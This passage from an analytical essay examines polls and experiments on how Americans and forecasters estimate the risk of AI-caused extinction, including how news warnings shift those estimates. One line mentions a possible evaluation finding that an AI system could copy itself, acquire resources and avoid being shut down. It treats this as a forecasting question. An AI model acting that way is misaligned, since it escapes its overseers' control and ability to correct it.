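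These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. Rounding makes both numbers approximate, but expecting extinction seems to make a voter barely more likely to consider AI a leading political issue. About two thirds of the voters who named AI didn't think extinction was likely, so most of them presumably had other problems in mind.

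Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. It is also possible that voters see nothing Congress could do about extinction, or that they say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about what it would mean.

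The gap helps explain how politicians could drop the subject in 2024 and 2025 without a change in public opinion. If only one voter in fifty both holds the belief and makes the issue a priority, a senator who stops mentioning extinction loses almost no voters. Political attention is therefore a poor guide to what voters believe about the risk. The Argument's poll came three months before Coxon's resignation, and repeating it would show whether the surge in attention raised the 27%, the 6% or both.

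YouGov's question measures concern rather than probability, so the ten-point fall could have happened without anyone lowering their estimate of the probability. LEAP asks its public sample for probabilities, but it began only in 2025.

People don't seem to answer these questions by working through the logic. In a YouGov survey that began in February 2026, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, four points fewer than were concerned about AI alone a month later. The broader question should have produced a much higher figure, because it also covers technologies such as nuclear weapons. Chance could explain why the figure was slightly lower instead, but the similar results suggest that people were giving a general reaction to the subject in both cases.

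Questions about likelihood have the same weakness. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central (2025) reported that most of them thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. These beliefs are compatible, since AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but it's more likely that many respondents agreed with whatever sounded plausible. The October result also can't be compared directly with the 27% in The Argument's poll the following summer, because the two polls used different questions. Comparing them would suggest that belief in extinction halved in seven months while AI's reputation was getting worse.

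### After Coxon's resignation

Several polls taken in September 2026 produced much higher numbers than YouGov's 45%. On 16 September, a week after Coxon's post, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear" in its headline for what looks like the same result. But a person who calls a risk moderate may not be afraid of it, and "moderate" could mean 2% or 40%.

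At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Coxon can't explain all of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73%. Part of it comes from people who didn't choose a side, who were 18% of YouGov's sample in the spring and about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures are 54% and 74%. The rest could come from the wording, since it is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. For example, an AI system that helped a terrorist make a virus could threaten human survival even if nearly everyone lived.

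Quinnipiac had not asked its survival question before, so its results can't show how much of the 73% was new. On an earlier question about AI in general, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned and 38% were very concerned, the same share as on the survival question. The match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if many people who dislike AI choose the strongest answer to any question about its dangers.

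The September poll repeated at least one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. After three weeks of intense coverage of extinction risk, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Fear of extinction might still have risen, since someone can find a chatbot useful at work and also worry about what more advanced AI will do.

Most people also had a different danger in mind from Coxon's. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A specialist who fears losing control of AI and a voter who fears what a dictator would do with it could both say they are very concerned about human survival, so the public's answers don't show agreement with any particular argument about how AI would kill people.

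The partisan gap among voters remained after the surge, even though politicians in both parties had taken up AI risk following Coxon's post. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September.

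Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after the warnings of September 2026. As in the United States, that worry could be about jobs or misinformation rather than extinction. Britain is still a useful comparison because its government was less involved in the American disputes that seem to have changed liberals' views. A British series with YouGov's American wording, going back to 2023, would help to show whether fear of extinction dipped in 2024 in a country where those disputes mattered less.

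## Experiments on whether warnings change estimates

Repeated polls can show that fear of AI and news about AI rose together, but not that one caused the other, because people were also trying new models and following politics. An experiment can isolate the effect of the news by showing warnings to some people and not to others. The few such studies suggest that a warning slightly raises the average answer immediately afterwards, and that people who already know the subject change their answers least. Nobody has reported whether these effects lasted.

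### Five headlines

The largest experiments took place in the first half of 2024, while attention was falling. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) surveyed 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which the Existential Risk Observatory also uses. The samples were 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

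Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. In February, people who had read the existential headlines rated existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did. In June the difference was 0.25 points.

These ratings can be roughly compared with a poll, although they aren't probabilities. The mean of a 1-to-5 rating is one plus the sum of the shares of people who answer at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. If the mean rises by 0.28, those four shares must rise by a combined 28 percentage points, or seven points each on average. YouGov's measure of concern about the end of the human race fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024. So five headlines can change people's answers by nearly as much as public concern fell over that period, at least for a few minutes.

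When Hoes and Gilardi used a finer scale in June, from 1 to 10, the headlines raised the rating by 0.31 points, about half the effect on the coarser scale relative to each scale's length. Once they corrected for the number of tests, that increase could easily be chance. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect.

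The question also mixed two beliefs, since someone can believe that AI is capable of killing everyone and still think it won't. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi worried instead that answers might mix how likely people thought an outcome was with how much impact it would have, so they added a separate question about each. The likelihood question, which covers the next ten years, is the closest their study comes to an estimate. They chart the answers but don't state in the article how much the existential headlines changed them.

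They mainly wanted to test a complaint like the one Buolamwini made in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent evidence of this. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In June, the difference was small and in the other direction, and every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

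In the February experiment, headlines about existential risk also raised people's rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points, almost two thirds as much as they raised the rating for existential harm. In the June experiment the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. If the February result is right, alarming headlines work partly by making people think worse of AI in general. Similarly, Americans' fear of extinction rose in 2025 along with their worries about deepfakes and lost creativity.

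### Short arguments, with and without replies

A smaller, more informal poll asked about 500 Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, both before and after they read one of eleven short arguments. One argument was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The other ten raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates rose for 20% of people, fell for 15% and stayed the same for 65%. Since nearly as many estimates fell as rose, much of the movement was probably noise.

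The decoy was one of the three worst arguments at raising estimates, as it should have been, but participants rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they thought it was a good argument about music. People can find a message compelling without changing their mind about extinction, and the reverse may also be true. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a message test on 1,063 Americans. They repeatedly showed each person four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Of six themes, existential risk did worst and jobs did best. These results could help a campaigner choose a slogan, but the test didn't measure whether anyone's estimate had changed.

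An early version of the informal poll printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Estimates rose overall once the pollsters removed the counterarguments. Newspapers often quote a critic alongside a warning, so doubling the number of articles about extinction in a month would not necessarily raise estimates.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, possibly because it put the experts' figure at around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so many people would have learned that experts were less worried than they themselves were. Reading the 5% figure, the most quoted number from ESPAI, may therefore have reassured some people.

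### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning seems to have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes at the talk, which was for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

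Attendees answered ESPAI's broadest question about extinction or disempowerment before and after the event, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40% and 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers for 89 of them. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

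The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a few people crossing 60% can be enough to move it.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise. If the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, the probability of at least 29 raising them would have been about 1 in 17,000. The rise depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

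| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity had no clear relationship with people's estimates before the event, so lower starting estimates don't explain why newcomers' estimates changed more. Newcomers had probably heard less of Soares's argument before. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people and may mean nothing.

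The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer beforehand was around 50%, ten times ESPAI's 5% in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. The study therefore can't show what the public thinks. It also can't show how people who find the idea absurd would react to the same talk, because they probably didn't attend.

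Without a control group, it is also unclear whether people's answers changed because of the arguments, an hour among worried people, a wish to be polite to the speaker, or more time to think about the question. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure and hoped that anonymous answers would reduce it. A better design would have sent half the volunteers, chosen at random, to an equally long talk by a sceptic or on another subject.

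Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise for everyone who answered the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Those 40 people would have to have lowered their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely after a talk like this one.

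### Eight weeks of argument

People who know the arguments well are much harder to persuade. In XPT, months of discussion failed to bring experts and superforecasters to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up by choosing 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and giving them more time and help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this project, which ran in April and May 2023, as attention was reaching its peak.

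The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two other experts, who had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

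They were forecasting whether an existential catastrophe would occur by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

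The sceptics' estimates hardly moved, and their median and mean went in opposite directions. The median sceptic's estimate changed by 0.02 percentage points after eighty hours of reading and argument, compared with 12 points for the average newcomer after an hour with Soares. However, the institute had picked sceptics who were still unpersuaded after XPT, so they were a hard group to move.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six said they had become less worried because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. One of them, who went from 60% to 30%, cited a shift in "public consciousness" since GPT-4 came out as part of the reason. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Together these three account for 38 of the roughly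 51 points by which the group's estimates fell in total.

The news was full of talk of extinction that spring, and the people who followed it most closely became less worried because they saw the attention as a sign that somebody would act. The availability heuristic predicts the opposite. Among AI experts in XPT, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 had also fallen, from 6% in their first private answers to 3% at the end of the tournament. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris) that growing interest in AI safety might explain this drop, though persuasion might too.

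If some specialists reason this way, the decline in attention should have made them more worried. Someone who cut their estimate in May 2023 because they expected regulation had good reason to raise it again when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Rosenberg and colleagues report no forecasts made after May 2023, so we don't know whether these participants did. The Harvard survey couldn't have detected this effect, because respondents had to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies.

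Participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and could bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

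The expected effect is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding so unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez that they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. That would be a tenfold increase, but with only a 1% chance of happening it adds very little to the change they should expect:

0.01 × (1% − 0.1%) = 0.009 percentage points

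The sceptics accepted that some evidence could change their estimates, but they didn't expect to see it by 2030. If it did appear, their estimates should rise sharply, whether or not newspapers reported it.

Much of the disagreement was about events after 2030. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The two sides were fairly close on the chance that AI would cause one of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, within the next thousand years. Concerned participants put it at 40% and sceptics at 30%. A sceptic who expects AI to take centuries to displace humans has little reason to raise her estimate for 2100 because of alarming events in a single month.

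For both groups of participants, one of the most informative questions was whether people they trusted would change their minds about the risk. Such a change could start a cascade of the sort Kuran and Sunstein described, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take it as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either effect could make a small community's estimates move together, and an outsider might find the two effects hard to distinguish.

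### The same people, two answers

The largest change in any of these studies came without a warning or new information about AI. Alongside XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions about extinction. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to those of superforecasters and experts.

The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants now answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

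The first estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median participant at first gave AI a 1-in-50 chance of wiping out humanity, but later thought this was a third as likely as a random baby growing up to be president.

The institute changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. When it removed the lowest examples in a later version, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have used that number, whatever it was, to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything could be.

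Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

The 1 in 30 million figure does not establish what the public really thinks, because examples can pull an answer towards them whether or not they are relevant. Examples can also make an answer more accurate. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she said 1 in 70,000, and the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against a known answer in this way. By September 2024 the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities and would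 presumably change their estimates less.

Two surveys can disagree widely even when they both use percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) notes that its earlier survey of Americans produced a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, more than seven times the 2% from the institute's graduates. The most common answer among the Americans was only about 1%.

Small changes in the public's probability estimates are hard to interpret. Suppose the median in LEAP's public sample rose from 2% to 3%. For some people, both numbers may mean "very unlikely", and their choice between them could depend on their mood or the previous question.

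As with ESPAI, a series that keeps the same wording can show a trend even if the estimates themselves are too high or too low. If many people move from 2% to 10%, they have very likely become more worried, but the change doesn't show that they now think extinction is five times as likely. The answer format has to stay the same too. In the informal poll of 500 Americans, people who chose from buttons that included "less than 1%" gave lower estimates than people who typed a number.

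Even with constant wording, a survey can't detect changes that its scale is too coarse to record. Someone who lowered her estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million during 2024 would have cut it by a factor of 1,000, but she might answer 0% both times on a survey that accepts only whole percentages.

### How long a warning lasts

A fall in coverage lowers people's estimates only if the effect of earlier coverage wears off. Suppose someone reads in 2023 that AI could cause extinction and raises her estimate of the risk from 2% to 5%. If she found the argument convincing and remembers it, she will still say 5% a year later, after coverage has fallen. If she was only reacting to a frightening headline, she will probably return to 2%. The experiments are consistent with both outcomes because they measured how people respond to a warning, but not whether the response lasts after the warnings stop.

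Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of their headlines within a single survey, and Kestin and Soares collected their second set of answers the same evening. The longest study, with the concerned and sceptical forecasters, lasted eight weeks. None of the researchers reports contacting participants again later.

How much warnings change estimates, and in which direction, seems to depend on what people already know. Newcomers who choose to listen can change their estimates by ten points or more in an hour, and survey participants change theirs a little after a few headlines. Specialists mostly keep their estimates, though some become less worried when everyone else starts to pay attention. A forecasting platform used by both newcomers and specialists could therefore show little change in a month when many users changed their minds in opposite directions.

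Measuring how long the effect lasts wouldn't be difficult. Hoes and Gilardi tracked who had taken part so they could exclude those people from the later experiments. They could instead have invited the February participants back in June and asked them the same questions without showing them any headlines.
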